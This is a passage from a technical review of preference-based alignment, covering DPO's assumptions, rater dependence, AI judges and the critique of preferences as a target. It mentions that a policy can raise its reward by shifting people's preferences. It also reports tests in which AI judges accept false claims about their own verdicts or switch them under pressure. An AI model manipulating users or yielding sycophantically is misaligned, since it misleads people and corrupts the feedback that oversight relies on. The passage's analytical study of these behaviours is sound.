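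An early step in the derivation of DPO uses a formula for the optimal policy that holds the reward fixed while the policy varies. If a system's output changes what people want, the reward depends on the policy. The formula then no longer gives the maximum, so the derivation fails, and a policy can raise its score by making people easier to please. A framework could write the reward as a function of context, time and past exposure to the model. Estimating that function would require repeating and rewording questions, randomizing the order, and measuring preferences before and after people use the system. Someone would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later preferences should count.

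### Whether labels are independent

The derivation of DPO treats each label as a separate draw, but one rater may supply hundreds. A standard formula from survey sampling shows the cost. If each rater gives n labels and any two labels from the same rater have correlation ρ, the number of labels needed for a given precision rises by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) · ρ

Lee estimates that detecting a true win rate of 56% with 90% probability takes about 731 independent judgements. If each rater gives 20 labels and those labels have a correlation of 0.05, it takes about 1,430. Lee found that almost no prompt appeared twice for the same pair of models in Chatbot Arena. This rules out repeated prompts as a source of dependence, but repeated voters and shared habits could still make the judgements dependent.

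By the same formula, if all the labels come from a single judge, they count as at most 1/ρ independent labels for learning what raters in general prefer. At a correlation of 0.05, that limit is 20, however many pairs the judge labels. Shared instructions have a similar effect, since a guideline that favours cautious answers influences everyone who follows it.

One mistake can affect a whole dataset. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, which many of the experiments described earlier used, had a scoring bug. People found it only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

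With many raters, dependence among their labels calls for wider error bars but not a new loss. A framework can also account for raters' habits by adding a term for each rater to the margin, which requires rater identifiers. The effect of a guideline is harder to estimate because data collected under a single guideline provide no comparison. To estimate it, developers would have to assign different guidelines to raters at random.

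### Labels from AI judges

Many of the labels in these datasets come from language models instead of people. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that they often disagreed with a specialised reward model about which response was better. The two disagreed less about pairs of computer programs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot. The comparison can't show which was wrong, since neither records what people prefer.

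This also affects the evidence about losses. Several methods discussed above trained on UltraFeedback and then reported win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model is again the judge. If the labeller and the evaluator are both biased towards long or confident answers, a loss that fits this bias more closely will score better, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether people would agree.

AI judges can be swayed after they give a verdict. Wu asked fifteen models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, to choose between two responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. DeepSeek R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when it had given its choice without reasons. In a separate test, Wu reported each model's choice correctly but pressed it to switch, and the median model did so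 91% of the time. Ordinary labelling asks for a single verdict with no follow-up, so these rates aren't label error rates. They matter more for systems in which judges debate or review one another's verdicts.

The flip model can represent an AI judge by treating the judge's verdict as a distorted copy of a human label, with a distortion that depends on the prompt and responses. Estimating the distortion requires pairs labelled by both people and the judge. A developer can send people mostly the pairs on which the judge has low confidence, because that confidence is recorded and the missing human labels therefore meet Rubin's condition of being missing at random. But people must also label some pairs on which the judge has high confidence, or the data will contain no evidence about the judge's mistakes on such pairs.

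### Preferences as a target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for, a philosophical objection that better measurement would not answer. It argues that a preference usually comes from several values and reasons, which a ranking discards. Some values may also be incommensurable, so that a person has no settled ranking of the options and no single utility can represent what the person cares about. The paper proposes aligning a system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected should be able to agree on. A writing tutor, for example, would owe students honest criticism even if they preferred praise.

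One reply is that preferences remain the most usable evidence. Comparisons are cheap to collect and cover cases that no written standard anticipates, and even with a standard, people must still judge whether a particular answer meets it. Ghafouri and colleagues take a similarly practical view. They recommend that developers test the validity of preference data, but they don't recommend abandoning RLHF.

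The reply is convincing about preferences as evidence, but it does little to answer the objection to using them as a target. If a student's choice is only evidence of good tutoring, a developer needs an account of how the choice relates to good tutoring, just as Lang and colleagues need an account of the rater's beliefs. A framework could model the agreed standard as a separate influence on choices, alongside taste, mood and wording. Fitting it would require data that a comparison alone lacks, such as the question the rater was answering, the reasons for the choice, and verdicts on the same responses from people applying the standard. DPO could train on those verdicts without any change to its formula, because its loss uses which response won but not what the rater was asked.
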